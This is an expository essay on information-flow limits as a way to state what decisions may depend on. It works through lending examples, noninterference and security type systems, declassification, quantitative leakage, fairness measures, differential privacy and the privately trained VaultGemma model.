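# Limits on information flow as a way to specify what AI decisions may depend on

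## What it means for a decision not to depend on something

An information-flow limit is a rule on how much one variable may influence another, or how much it may reveal about another. Such a rule might require that race not affect who gets a loan, that a chatbot's answers not draw on one patient's record, or that an agent's actions reveal nothing about a password. The fact or input that the decision may not depend on, such as the race, record or password in these examples, is the protected variable. Computer security researchers have studied such rules since the 1970s, because a program that handles secret data may leak it through its public output. Researchers on fairness, statistical databases and AI safety later wrote rules of the same form, mostly for their own reasons and in their own vocabulary.

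People state requirements this way largely because it is easier to say what a decision should ignore than what it should conclude. A bank can't know which applicants will repay, and people disagree about what a fair set of loans would look like, but they can still agree that race should play no part. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed instead that a fair system treat similar people similarly, which requires a numerical measure of how similar any two applicants are for the purpose at hand. *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination* (Datta, Sen and Tschantz, 2018) notes that the proposal leaves this measure largely abstract, since it depends on what the system is used for. A prohibition on using race requires no such measure, but it doesn't ensure good lending, since a bank could satisfy it by tossing a coin for every applicant.

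A more basic difficulty is that "depend" has at least two meanings, and a decision can be completely independent of something in one sense yet depend heavily on it in another.

### Two lending rules

Suppose that 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. The bank's file on each person contains only their group, their area (north or south) and an ID number. In group A, 80 people live in the north and 20 in the south. In group B, 20 live in the north and 80 in the south. The ID numbers are unrelated to group or area, and half the people in each combination of group and area have an even one.

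Under Rule 1, the bank lends to everyone in the north. Changing only the group entry on any application would not change the decision. Yet 80% of group A get a loan, compared with 20% of group B.

Under Rule 2, the bank lends to members of A whose ID number is even and to members of B whose ID number is odd. The loan rate is now 50% in both groups, but if the clerk changed the group entry on any of the 200 applications, the decision on that application would flip.

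So "does not change with the group" and "reveals nothing about the group" are different requirements, and neither implies the other. More realistic programs can have the same problem as Rule 2. Teuber and Beckert (2023), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a loan program that approves only small loans for one gender and only large loans for the other. If the requested amounts are spread evenly over the range and the cut-off is in the middle, both genders have the same approval rate, so someone who looked only at approvals and refusals would find nothing wrong.

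### How much a decision reveals

Conditioning on something means considering only the cases where it is true and recalculating the probabilities. Half of the 200 applicants belong to group A, but 80 of the 100 people who get a loan under Rule 1 do. Conditioning on "got a loan" thus raises the probability of "belongs to A" from 50% to 80%. The calculation is the same whether this probability describes the smaller population of borrowers or what an observer should believe about a stranger after learning that they got a loan. Two variables are statistically independent when conditioning on one never changes the probabilities of the other. Under Rule 2, the decision and the group are independent because 50 of the 100 borrowers belong to A, the same proportion as among all applicants.

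Mutual information puts a number on the departure from independence. It is the average amount, in bits, that one variable tells about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. The formula compares how often each combination of values occurs with how often it would occur if the variables were independent:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\log_2\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

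Under Rule 1, "A with a loan" and "B without" each cover 40% of applicants, and the other two combinations cover 10% each. If group and decision were independent, each combination would cover 25%. The mutual information is 0.8 × log₂(1.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits. Identifying the group with certainty takes 1 bit, so the decision reveals slightly more than a quarter of that information. Under Rule 2, each combination covers 25%, so every logarithm is zero and the mutual information is too.

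That zero holds only for someone who sees nothing but the decision. An observer who also knows Rule 2 and sees the ID number can work out the group with certainty, so the decision then provides the full 1 bit of information about the group. Rule 2 in effect encrypts the group entry, with the ID number as the key.

### What happens when one input changes

Mutual information measures how strongly two variables are related, but explaining why they are related requires a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. A formula computes each variable from its direct causes. For Rule 1, the formula for the decision is "lend if the area is north", so the graph has an arrow from area to decision and none from the group entry to the decision. The group entry and the decision still share 0.28 bits of information. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing,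 Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) gives the general reason, which is that two variables can share information with no arrow between them when a third variable influences both. If, say, the region a family came from determined both its group and where it lives now, group and loan would be related although neither affects the other.

An intervention replaces the formula for one variable with a chosen constant and leaves the rest of the mechanism unchanged. Under Rule 1, intervening gives a different result from conditioning. Conditioning on "the file says A" picks out 100 people, and 80 of them get loans. An intervention that writes "A" into all 200 files does not change where anyone lives, so the same 100 northerners get loans and the rate is 50%. Writing "B" into every file also gives 50%.

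The result depends on which variable the intervention sets. Datta and colleagues distinguish a person's actual race from the entry that a system reads, and allow interventions only on the entry. Changing someone's actual race, if that means anything, would probably also change the person's spouse, address and job, and the comparison would no longer be about the lending system. Other researchers want to count such indirect effects. In an invented model by Teuber and Beckert, age group affects where people live, and postcode feeds into a credit score. A program that reads only the score still gives a different answer 27% of the time when an intervention moves a person from one age group to the next. In the lending example, area is a proxy for group, meaning a permitted input from which someone can partly infer the protected variable. Rule 1 "depends on the group" in a causal sense only if group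 membership itself affects where people live, which cannot be determined from the bank's files.

Averages can hide an influence even when the intervention is the right one. Under Rule 2, writing "A" into all 200 files gives loans to the even-numbered applicants, and writing "B" gives them to the odd-numbered ones. Half the applicants get loans either way, so the average doesn't show that the letter changes every applicant's decision. Janzing and colleagues use a case with the same logic to criticize some standard measures of causal strength. In their case, one input's influence is clear for each fixed value of the other input but disappears when averaged over that other input.

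Randomized experiments can miss dependence in the same way. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) illustrates such experiments with a drug trial on four types of mice: those that live regardless, those that die regardless, those that die only if treated, and those that die only if untreated. If half the mice died only with the drug and the other half only without it, the death rates in the two arms would match and the trial would show no effect. Rule 2 produces the same mixture. Holding the other inputs fixed avoids the problem. Tschantz and colleagues proved that information flows from a protected input to an output, in the computer-security sense, exactly when changing the protected input can change the output (or its probabilities) while the other inputs stay the same.

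| | Rule 1: lend to the north | Rule 2: lend to A if even, B if odd |
|---|---|---|
| Loan rate among people in A / in B | 80% / 20% | 50% / 50% |
| Mutual information between decision and group | about 0.28 bits | 0 bits |
| Loan rate after writing "A" / "B" into every file | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Decisions that flip when one file's group entry changes | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

A theorem of Datta and colleagues explains the pattern. When the protected input is statistically independent of all the other inputs, comparing loan rates between groups must lead to the same conclusion as comparing them between interventions. Under Rule 1, the two comparisons lead to different conclusions because group is associated with area. Under Rule 2, the only other input that matters is the ID number, which is independent of group, so the two comparisons lead to the same conclusion. Neither reveals the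 problem, which shows up only in the last row of the table, where applicants are considered one at a time.

### Privacy and nondiscrimination

These distinctions come from no single field. Datta and colleagues argue that privacy researchers and discrimination researchers have been having the same dispute, over whether to count statistical association or causal influence, and they lay out the main requirements in a table:

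| | Associative | Causal |
|---|---|---|
| Nondiscrimination | Disparate impact | Disparate treatment |
| Privacy | Statistical nondisclosure | Differential privacy |

In US law, disparate impact is mainly about how often members of different groups suffer a bad outcome, while disparate treatment is about whether someone suffered it because of group membership. Statistical nondisclosure requires that seeing an output not change an observer's beliefs about a secret. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output.

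Datta and colleagues claim that moving between rows changes the meaning of the variables but not the basic mathematics, while moving between columns replaces conditioning with intervention. In the associative column, one compares the probability of an output given different values of the protected variable, whereas in the causal column one compares its probability after *setting* the protected input to different values. Rule 1 appears to fail in the associative column, and Rule 2 in the causal column when applicants are considered one at a time. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out intent, which is central to disparate treatment in court, and the exceptions in both bodies of norms, such as business necessity for employers or court orders for doctors.

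A proof in one row carries over to the other. Dwork and Moni Naor had shown that no useful output can be uninformative to every possible observer. In their example, an ordinary reader learns nothing about the broadcaster Terry Gross from a table of women's average heights by nationality, but someone who already knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can use it to work out Gross's height. Applied to discrimination, the theorem implies that a system that hires some people and not others will have unequal rates in *some* subpopulation. Under Rule 2, for instance, if we leave out the 50 members of group B who got loans, every loan among the remaining 150 people goes to group A. Datta and colleagues grant that subpopulations like this are contrived, but they show that a requirement to "reveal nothing" is incomplete until someone specifies to whom, or in which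 population.

Associative limits can also be broad. If the protected variable is whether a person has cancer, a strict ban on association forbids publishing whether the person smokes, since smokers get cancer more often. A causal limit on the use of the diagnosis does not forbid this.

### What goes into a decision and what comes out

Datta and colleagues describe a further division within privacy, between use and inference. A limit on use forbids some action from depending on a sensitive fact, while a limit on inference requires that an observer stay ignorant of the fact to some degree. Breaking one limit can lead to breaking the other, but doesn't have to. A decision that uses a secret reveals nothing about it to people who don't know how the two are related, and people who learn a secret may choose not to use it.

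Use limits can be thought of as governing what flows into a decision, and inference limits as governing what flows out. They call for different measures. If a bank deletes the group column from its files, it strictly limits what flows in, but 0.28 bits still flow out under Rule 1. Equal loan rates for A and B are a limit on what flows out, but a bank that also wants to take area into account will usually have to look at the group column to achieve them, which the use limit forbids.

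AI safety researchers have considered both kinds. *Policy restrictions and secret keeping AI* defines an AI whose actions have no mutual information with a chosen secret, such as a computer password. This limits the AI's outputs, whatever it may know. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* considers keeping facts about people from reaching the AI at all, but treats this as something to revisit only if other approaches turn out to be dead ends. That reluctance seems sensible, because a design that is safe only while the AI does not know something stops being safe once the AI works it out, whereas a limit on outputs could in principle still hold.

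Researchers have turned these ideas into quite different requirements. The strictest, noninterference, comes from computer security and requires the permitted output to stay the same whatever value the protected input takes. Differential privacy relaxes this by letting one person's data change the probability of each output, but only slightly. Equal rates across groups and perfect secrecy both require the output to be statistically independent of the protected variable. Some fairness researchers forbid certain causal routes from the protected variable to the decision and allow the rest. In AI safety, one proposal is to write the limit into an agent's objective, so that the agent gets no credit for effects that run through a delicate state. A delicate state is a part of the world, such as users' preferences, that the agent should not use as a means to its goal. Another proposal is to limit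 how much an AI may change the world compared with a baseline, such as the AI doing nothing. Theorists of contextual privacy think that the setting decides which flows are appropriate. For example, a diagnosis may go from patient to doctor but not from doctor to employer. Some critics argue that rules should target outcomes directly instead of limiting information.

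## The view that the output must stay the same when a protected input changes

The strictest of these requirements grew out of a practical worry about software. Suppose someone downloads a program to prepare their tax return. The program needs their financial records, and it also needs to send the vendor a billing message. In *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, Smith asks how the user can know that the message doesn't also carry the records. Access controls and encryption limit who gets the data, but here the user has to give the data to the program. Inspecting the messages doesn't help much either, because a program can easily disguise what it sends. Security researchers therefore looked for a condition on the program itself.

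### Noninterference

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer considered a computer whose users issue commands and see outputs. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Deleting the first group's commands from any sequence and running the rest must therefore give the second group exactly the same output. For example, suppose that a file doesn't exist at the start, and that the commands for creating and editing it do not interfere with a certain user. That user must always get the answer that the file doesn't exist, even after someone else has created it.

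For a single program the condition is simpler. Call an input or output *high* if it is secret and *low* if it is public. Let P(g, u) be the low output of program P when the high input is g and the low inputs are u. Noninterference requires

$$P(g_1,u)=P(g_2,u)\quad\text{for all } g_1,\ g_2 \text{ and } u.$$

In the tax example, g is the financial records, u is everything else and P(g, u) is the billing message. The program may read the records, and the tax return may depend on them, because the return is a high output that goes only to the tax office. Only the billing message has to stay the same whatever the records contain. The formula has no probabilities, so nobody has to estimate how common different records are. What the vendor already knows doesn't matter either, because a vendor who knows u and the program could work out the message without seeing it, and so learns nothing from it.

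The guarantee covers only the outputs that somebody thought to list. Smith describes a program that seems to do the same amount of work whatever the secret is. On one server, though, it took twice as long when the secret was zero, because of how the processor stored recently used data, so anyone who timed the program could learn something about the secret. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, add that a smart card draws its power from the card reader, so whoever controls the reader can measure how much power each computation takes.

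For programs that make random choices, the condition must be that the high input does not change the *probability* of any low output. Smith gives an example from John McLean in which one process copies a secret number between 1 and 100 into a public variable, another writes a random number between 1 and 100 into it, and a coin flip decides which goes first. Whatever the secret is, the variable can end up holding any number from 1 to 100. But it holds the secret with probability 101/200 and each other number with probability 1/200.

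### Labels and types

Trying every combination of inputs is impractical for most real programs, so the alternative is to label each variable and check that information moves only in permitted directions. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) starts from an ordering of the labels. In the military case, they form a single line from unclassified to top secret, and information may flow up but not down. In another of Denning's examples, a system holds medical, financial and criminal records, and each label is a set of these categories. A report that combines medical and financial data gets both categories in its label, and may flow only to files whose labels also include both. In general, a result gets the lowest label that is at least as high as the labels of everything that went into it. The same method can track trustworthiness by labelling outside data as tainted and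 keeping it out of untainted variables. Some designs for AI agents use labels for both secrecy and trustworthiness.

Denning distinguishes explicit from implicit flows of information. An explicit flow copies information, either directly or through a calculation. An implicit flow happens when a program branches on a secret and does something different in each branch.

A type system for information flow is a set of rules that catches both before the program runs. With only two labels, H for high and L for low, Smith's version comes down to this:

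1. An expression is H if it contains any H variable, and L otherwise.
2. A program may not assign an H expression to an L variable.
3. Inside a branch or loop whose condition is H, a program may not assign anything to an L variable.

Here are four of Smith's example statements, arranged as one program. The variable `secret` is H and `leak` is L.

```
1   leak := 76318
2   if secret is even then leak := 0 else leak := 1
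3   leak := secret
4   secret := leak
```

Line 1 passes, because a constant is L and `leak` is L. Line 2 fails because its condition contains `secret`, which makes the condition H, and rule 3 therefore forbids assigning to `leak` in either branch. Each assignment would be harmless alone, since 0 and 1 are constants too. But without rule 3, `leak` would hold the last binary digit of the secret, and a loop could extract the other digits the same way. Line 3 copies directly from H to L, which rule 2 forbids. Line 4 moves public information into a secret variable and passes. Without lines 2 and 3, the whole program passes. Smith proves that every passing program satisfies noninterference, provided that it finishes running.

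The converse is false. If we moved line 4 to the top, `secret` would hold a copy of a public number before the other lines ran, and nothing would leak. The rules would still reject the program, because they label the variable, not its current contents. *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* (Denning and Denning, 1977) describes a program that copies z to y only if x is zero and x is also not zero. The copying never happens, but the paper's procedure rejects the program whenever the policy forbids a flow from z to y. The paper also shows that no procedure can get every case right, since it would have to determine whether an arbitrary computation halts.

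### Why watching one run is not enough

Suppose `leak` starts at 0 and the program is "if `secret` is 1, set `leak` to 1". When the secret is 0, the program makes no assignment, so a monitor that checks each assignment as it happens has nothing to check. Yet an observer who sees that `leak` is still 0 learns that the secret isn't 1, because a run with a secret of 1 would have set `leak` to 1.

A monitor can guard against this by treating everything after such a branch as secret. But then labels only rise, and the program's results end up with labels too high for their intended use. Sabelfeld and Myers think this effect, called label creep, makes run-time labelling too restrictive to be generally useful. A type system does better because it also examines the branch that the program doesn't take.

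In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) define a hyperproperty as a requirement on the whole set of a program's possible runs. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on what other runs the program could produce. A rule such as "never write to the network after reading a file", by contrast, can be checked on each run separately. Two runs whose inputs differ only in the secret can be enough to refute noninterference, if their low outputs differ. Establishing noninterference by testing alone would require checking every such pair.

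A specification can also satisfy a hyperproperty while a program that follows the specification violates it, which can't happen with ordinary rules about individual runs. Suppose a specification lets a system output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without saying how to choose. Either output is possible whatever the secret is. If a programmer implements this by always outputting the secret bit, the specification allows every run, yet the system leaks the secret every time.

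### Where noninterference is too strong

Noninterference forbids a password checker, because whether it accepts a guess depends on the password. It also treats an encrypted message as a leak, because the message varies with the original text. A census office couldn't publish population totals either, because each total depends on individual answers. Smith thinks this mismatch between what the theory enforces and what people want was one reason the method had seen so little practical use. The usual repairs are to specify exceptions or limit how much information can leak.

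Declassification is a stated exception that lets a specified part of the protected information through. One way to define it is to require the same output only for pairs of inputs that agree on the released part. If a payroll program may release only the average salary, its output must be the same for any two lists of salaries with the same average. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort such policies by what they release, who controls the release, where in the program it happens and when. Their example of a card payment shows that specifying only what may be released isn't enough. Suppose a shop may record up to four digits of a card number with each purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are recorded can get all sixteen in four purchases.

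An exception can also release much more than its author meant. Suppose a policy allows a program to publish a hash of a password, which is a scrambled version that nobody can feasibly unscramble. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that the program could publish the password itself and still meet the formal condition, as long as no other password has the same hash. The condition only requires the program to produce the same output for passwords with the same hash, and here no two different passwords share one. The exception's author was relying on the limits of real computers, but the formal condition allows for an observer with unlimited computing power, who could work out the password from the hash.

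The mathematics doesn't determine which exceptions are acceptable. Releasing an average salary seems fine in a company of a thousand people, but in a department of two, each person can use it to work out what the other earns. Smith considers exceptions reasonable when a trustworthy and competent programmer writes them. If the software might be malicious and its author also wrote the exceptions, it is unclear what passing the check guarantees.

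### Limiting the amount that leaks

The other repair is to measure the leak in bits and set a maximum, which is the aim of quantitative information flow. Teuber and Beckert illustrate one such measure with a checker for a password that has only three possible values, all equally likely. Before trying anything, an attacker has a 1/3 chance of guessing it. The attacker then makes one attempt. With probability 1/3 it succeeds and the attacker knows the password. With probability 2/3 it fails, which leaves two candidates and a 1/2 chance of picking the right one. The chance of a correct guess after the attempt is therefore

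$$\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac23.$$

The min-entropy of a secret is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the best single guess is right. The leak is how much the output reduces the min-entropy. Here, the leak is log₂(2/3 ÷ 1/3), or 1 bit.

Mutual information is more familiar, but it is an average, so it can hide a large chance that the whole secret leaks. Suppose a program holds a random 64-bit key. It publishes the whole key if the key is divisible by 8, and otherwise prints "1". The mutual information between the key and the output is about 8.2 bits. A program that always publishes the last 9 bits of the key has a mutual information of 9 bits, so by this measure it leaks slightly more. But an attacker who sees the first program's output has at least a 1 in 8 chance of identifying the key, whereas the second program leaves 2⁵⁵ equally likely candidates. By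 the min-entropy measure, the first program leaks about 61 bits and the second leaks 9.

Someone still has to choose the maximum, and the right choice depends on facts outside the program. If there are a million equally likely passwords instead of three, one attempt raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to two in a million. This is also a leak of 1 bit, but it is harmless unless the attacker can keep trying. A maximum also doesn't restrict which information gets out, so a limit of 1 bit on leaks from a medical file would allow a program to reveal the result of an HIV test.

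### Group membership as the secret

In *Algorithmic Fairness and Secure Information Flow*, Beckert, Kirsten and Schefczyk proposed treating attributes such as race, gender or age as the secret input, and the decision about a person as the public output. The formula is the same, except that g is now the person's group and u is the rest of their file. Tools that security researchers built to find leaks can then be used to look for discrimination.

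Teuber and Beckert tried this on the software that the German government publishes for calculating wage tax. The program takes an employee's religion as an input because Germany also has a church tax, and an error in the code could have let religion affect the ordinary wage tax. With 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer, nobody could test all the combinations. An automatic tool showed that religion had no influence on the wage tax in any version from 2015 to 2023. This case is close to ideal for noninterference because the requirement is uncontroversial, there is a good reason for the program to hold the protected fact, and the program is about 1,500 lines of ordinary code. Beckert and colleagues concede that programs produced by machine learning mostly can't be analyzed this way.

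Exceptions also carry over to this view. Beckert and colleagues suggest that a lender might justifiably consider whether an applicant will finish repaying before retirement. The policy would then let the program check whether age plus the length of the loan exceeds the retirement age, and forbid every other use of age. They want such exceptions settled before the program is written, so that a tool can check the finished code against them.

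Teuber and Beckert went further with what they call restricted information flow. A stated rule R sorts applicants into categories, using both their group and their other inputs. If changing only an applicant's group leaves the category the same, it must leave the decision the same as well:

$$R(g_1,u)=R(g_2,u)\ \Rightarrow\ P(g_1,u)=P(g_2,u).$$

They originally stated that, when group is independent of the other inputs, this guarantees equal acceptance rates for all groups within each category. A corrigendum to the paper withdraws the result, because Marco Favier found a counterexample. It has two groups, A and B, and one other input, which is true or false with equal probability in both groups:

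| Applicant | Category | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A, true | 0 | accept |
| A, false | 1 | accept |
| B, true | 1 | reject |
| B, false | 0 | reject |

The program accepts every member of A and rejects every member of B, but it satisfies restricted information flow. Changing only the group always moves an applicant into the other category, and the rule doesn't require the same decision across categories. As with the password hash, the exception allows the output to reveal the whole secret. The corrigendum also withdraws a similar result about exceptions that apply under a stated condition, while the results on plain noninterference and on quantities stand. Writing an exception down lets an auditor see and argue about it, but doesn't limit how unequal the decisions can be.

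Noninterference does imply equal acceptance rates *if group is independent of all the other inputs*. Under noninterference the decision depends only on the other inputs, u, and independence means that u has the same distribution in every group, so the decisions do too. Without independence the conclusion can fail, as it did for the bank that lent only to people in the north.

For programs that use group to some extent, Teuber and Beckert propose a measure called fairness spread. For each value of u, take the acceptance rate of the best-treated group, subtract that of the worst-treated group, and average the differences over the population:

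$$S=\sum_u \Pr[U=u]\cdot\max_{g_1,g_2}\big(\mu(g_1,u)-\mu(g_2,u)\big),$$

where μ(g, u) is the probability of acceptance. If the program makes no random choices, S is the share of applicants whose decision would flip under some change of group. In one of their examples, applicants need a credit score of 6 out of 10, but older ones need an 8. Age therefore matters only to people who score 6 or 7. The spread is 0.2 if all ten scores are equally common, and 0.3 if 30% of people have one of those two scores. The rule that lent to one group on even ID numbers and to the other on odd ones has a spread of 1, the maximum, despite its equal loan rates.

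Teuber and Beckert first considered using an observer's chance of guessing the group, as in the password example. This works badly when groups differ in size. If 98% of applicants belong to one group, the best guess is nearly always that group, and a program could reject the entire minority without improving the observer's guesses, as long as it also rejected a few percent of the majority. They therefore calculate the chance as if all groups were equally large, and prove that fairness spread follows directly from the result.

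### Leaving out the group field

The easiest way to satisfy noninterference is to delete the group from the file. Fairness researchers call this fairness through unawareness. It does nothing about proxies, such as location in the case of the bank that lent to the north without looking at anyone's group.

A spread of zero can mislead for the same reason. In Teuber and Beckert's model where older people get better credit scores because of their postcodes, the program that does not use age has a spread of 0.27 instead of zero. The program that requires higher scores from older applicants offsets part of their advantage, so its spread is 0.23 and it is the fairer of the two by this measure.

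The car insurance example is starker. An insurer wants to charge aggressive drivers more but can't observe aggressiveness directly. It can observe engine power, which in the model depends on both aggressiveness and gender. If the insurer uses engine power alone, 36% of drivers would have got a different decision had they been of the other gender. If it also uses gender, it can subtract gender's contribution to engine power and judge aggressiveness alone, and the figure falls to zero. This second rule violates noninterference, but it removes gender's influence on the decision. Both models are made up, so the percentages don't describe real lenders or insurers, but the examples show that deleting a field can make a decision depend *more* on the protected fact.

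Goguen and Meseguer explicitly set aside the inference of forbidden facts from permitted ones. Security researchers could mostly ignore this problem because a well-chosen password is random, and so unrelated to anything else a program reads. But a person's race or age is related to their address, income and work history. Beckert and colleagues note that program analysis can detect such a proxy only if someone supplies the correlation, since the code doesn't contain it.

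## The view that one person's data may change the output only slightly

Differential privacy relaxes noninterference enough for a census office to publish approximate totals. It lets the output change only slightly when one person's data changes, and this limit applies to each person separately.

Exact totals can reveal information about individuals. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) imagine asking a medical database how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Both answers cover a large group, but subtracting one from the other shows whether Mr. X has the trait. The database could refuse suspicious pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information. The alternative is to add random noise to the true answer, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues describe in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity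 in Private Data Analysis* (2017), first presented in 2006.

### The definition

Let M be a computation that makes random choices, and let D and D′ be any two databases that differ in one person's row. M is ε-differentially private if

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set S of possible outputs. The probabilities come only from M's own random choices. The number e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets how much one row may matter. If ε is 0.1, adding, removing or changing a row can raise the probability of any result by about 11% at most. If ε is 1, the probability can nearly triple. If ε is 0, it can't change at all, which is noninterference, as Tschantz, Sen and Datta point out in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2019).

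Because the rule covers every possible output, it also covers whatever people do with the output. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the example of an insurer that consults a database before deciding whether to cover someone. That person's chance of getting coverage is nearly the same whether or not the database includes them. The rule also forbids a program that publishes one person's file in one run out of a million, because the same output would be impossible without that person's row.

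For a simple count, it is enough to add noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Laplace distribution. If ε is 0.1, each answer is off by about 10 on average. An error that size hardly matters for a national total, but it hides whether Mr. X is in the data, because his presence changes the count by only 1.

### Randomized response

The oldest method of this kind, which the statistician S. L. Warner introduced in 1965, needs no trusted database. Suppose a survey asks whether people have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, they answer truthfully. If it lands tails, they flip again and say "yes" or "no" according to the second flip.

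Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. The survey can still estimate how many people have cheated, because if a share p of people have, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If 40% say "yes", the best estimate is that 30% have cheated.

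An observer who thought a person had a 10% chance of being a cheat should raise this to 25% after hearing "yes". That is a real increase, but the person can still plausibly say that the "yes" came from the coin.

### Repeated use and groups

The protection weakens each time the data is used. If the survey asks the same person twice, with fresh coin flips, a cheat says "yes" both times with probability 9/16 and an honest person with probability 1/16. The ratio is now 9, so ε has doubled to 2.2. After two yeses, the observer who started with a 10% belief that the person cheated should now be at 50%. In general, two computations with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined budget of at most ε₁ + ε₂, even if the first result determines which computation comes second. Further calculations on published results use none of the budget unless they use the original data again.

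Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, partly because people's data goes into many databases over a lifetime. A small ε for one study doesn't show that a person's total privacy loss is small. Dwork and Roth prove that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy under any method, not just differential privacy.

Groups get weaker protection for a similar reason. If the rows of k people are changed one at a time, each change can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε, so the bound for the whole group is e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, one person can change a probability by up to 11%, but 30 people can change it by up to a factor of 20. Some weakening is unavoidable, because an output that barely changed when everyone's data changed would be useless.

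### A limit on effects

Tschantz and colleagues argue that the definition limits causal effects, rather than promising that observers will learn almost nothing about anyone. They imagine Ada and her son Byron deciding whether to join a survey about a genetic disease. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that Byron has the disease exactly when Ada does, and that both answer by randomized response.

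An intervention that changes only Ada's record, just before she flips her coin, changes the probability of two "yes" answers by a factor of 3, as promised. Conditioning on Ada having the disease changes it by a factor of 9, because it implies that Byron has the disease too. Byron's answer therefore tells an observer as much about Ada as a second answer from her would. An intervention on Ada's genes would also give a factor of 9, since Byron inherits them.

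Tschantz and colleagues prove that differential privacy holds exactly when, in any population, setting one person's record to a different value changes the probability of each output by a factor of at most e^ε. This causal statement about records requires no assumption about how people's records are related, but the corresponding statement about conditioning does. It holds if the records are independent, or if the observer already knows everyone else's. In the example, an observer who knows Byron's status has nothing left to learn about Ada's.

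Dwork's parable of Mary, a smoker, shows why the definition limits only the effect of a person's own data. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. They would have risen whether or not she took part, so the harm came from the finding rather than her participation. The finding may also help Mary if it leads her to quit. A rule that prevented anyone from learning about Mary's cancer risk would have to prevent the study from finding anything about smokers.

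Tschantz and colleagues discuss a less comfortable case, a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Private training would ensure that no single participant had much effect on the network, but anyone could still use it on a photograph of a participant or a stranger. Someone worried about the network would gain little by refusing to take part and would have to persuade other people to refuse.

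### The objection from correlated records

In 2011, Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala argued that a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part, and that this evidence is confined to that person's row only when the rows are independent. In their example, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice and Charlie, who then connect. Deleting Bob's account and his connections leaves the link between Alice and Charlie in place.

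*Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, by Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty, describes an attack on real data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network. They combined differentially private answers with information about who users' friends were to infer where the users had been. They propose adding more noise when records are related. They acknowledge that this requires knowing how strongly the records are related, and an underestimate could leave too little noise.

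Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments on their post that the guarantee never depended on independence. It covers data *from* a person, whereas they wanted to protect facts *about* a person, and McSherry doubts that this aim counts as privacy. If Ada's relatives donate their genomes, it isn't obvious that Ada has a right to stop them to keep her own genome secret. Mittal answered that engineers apply differential privacy to social and genetic data without drawing this distinction, so users may not get the protection they expect.

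McSherry is right about the definition, and nobody in the dispute contests the mathematics. But Mittal's point matters for anyone who uses the definition to specify what a system may reveal. The assurance that "your data will barely affect the result" helps Ada decide whether to join, but it is little help to a hospital asking whether publishing will expose a family. The hospital could count the whole family as one unit and add noise accordingly, but it would then have to decide which relatives to include.

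Building the correlations into the definition can also weaken its protection. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* examines a definition that counts an output as private if a simulator could have simulated it without the person's record. When records are strongly correlated, the simulator can reconstruct the missing record from the others, so even publishing the entire database counts as private.

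### Training a model privately

A language model learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, over many small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient for each one, which is the direction of adjustment that would most improve the model's predictions on that example. An unusual example can have a very large gradient and so leave a lasting mark on the model. Private training changes the step as follows:

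1. Pick a random batch of examples.
2. Compute each example's gradient separately and *clip* it, which means shrinking it to a fixed maximum length C if it is longer.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Adjust the parameters using the noisy sum.

Clipping limits what any one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Each step uses up some of the privacy budget. Simply adding up the steps would give a very large total, but more careful accounting gives a smaller one because each example enters only a small random share of the batches.

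Google researchers used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. An ε of 2 allows a factor e^ε of about 7.4. The δ (delta) is a small allowance added to the right-hand side of the definition, which lets the probabilities of very unlikely outputs change by more than this factor. The guarantee limits the effect of any one training sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words).

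To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave VaultGemma 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no exact or near-exact copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model without private training had produced some. Private training considerably reduced accuracy, however. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in a trivia test correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and 6% for the 2019 model GPT-2. On easy science questions, the scores were 52%, 71% and 51%.

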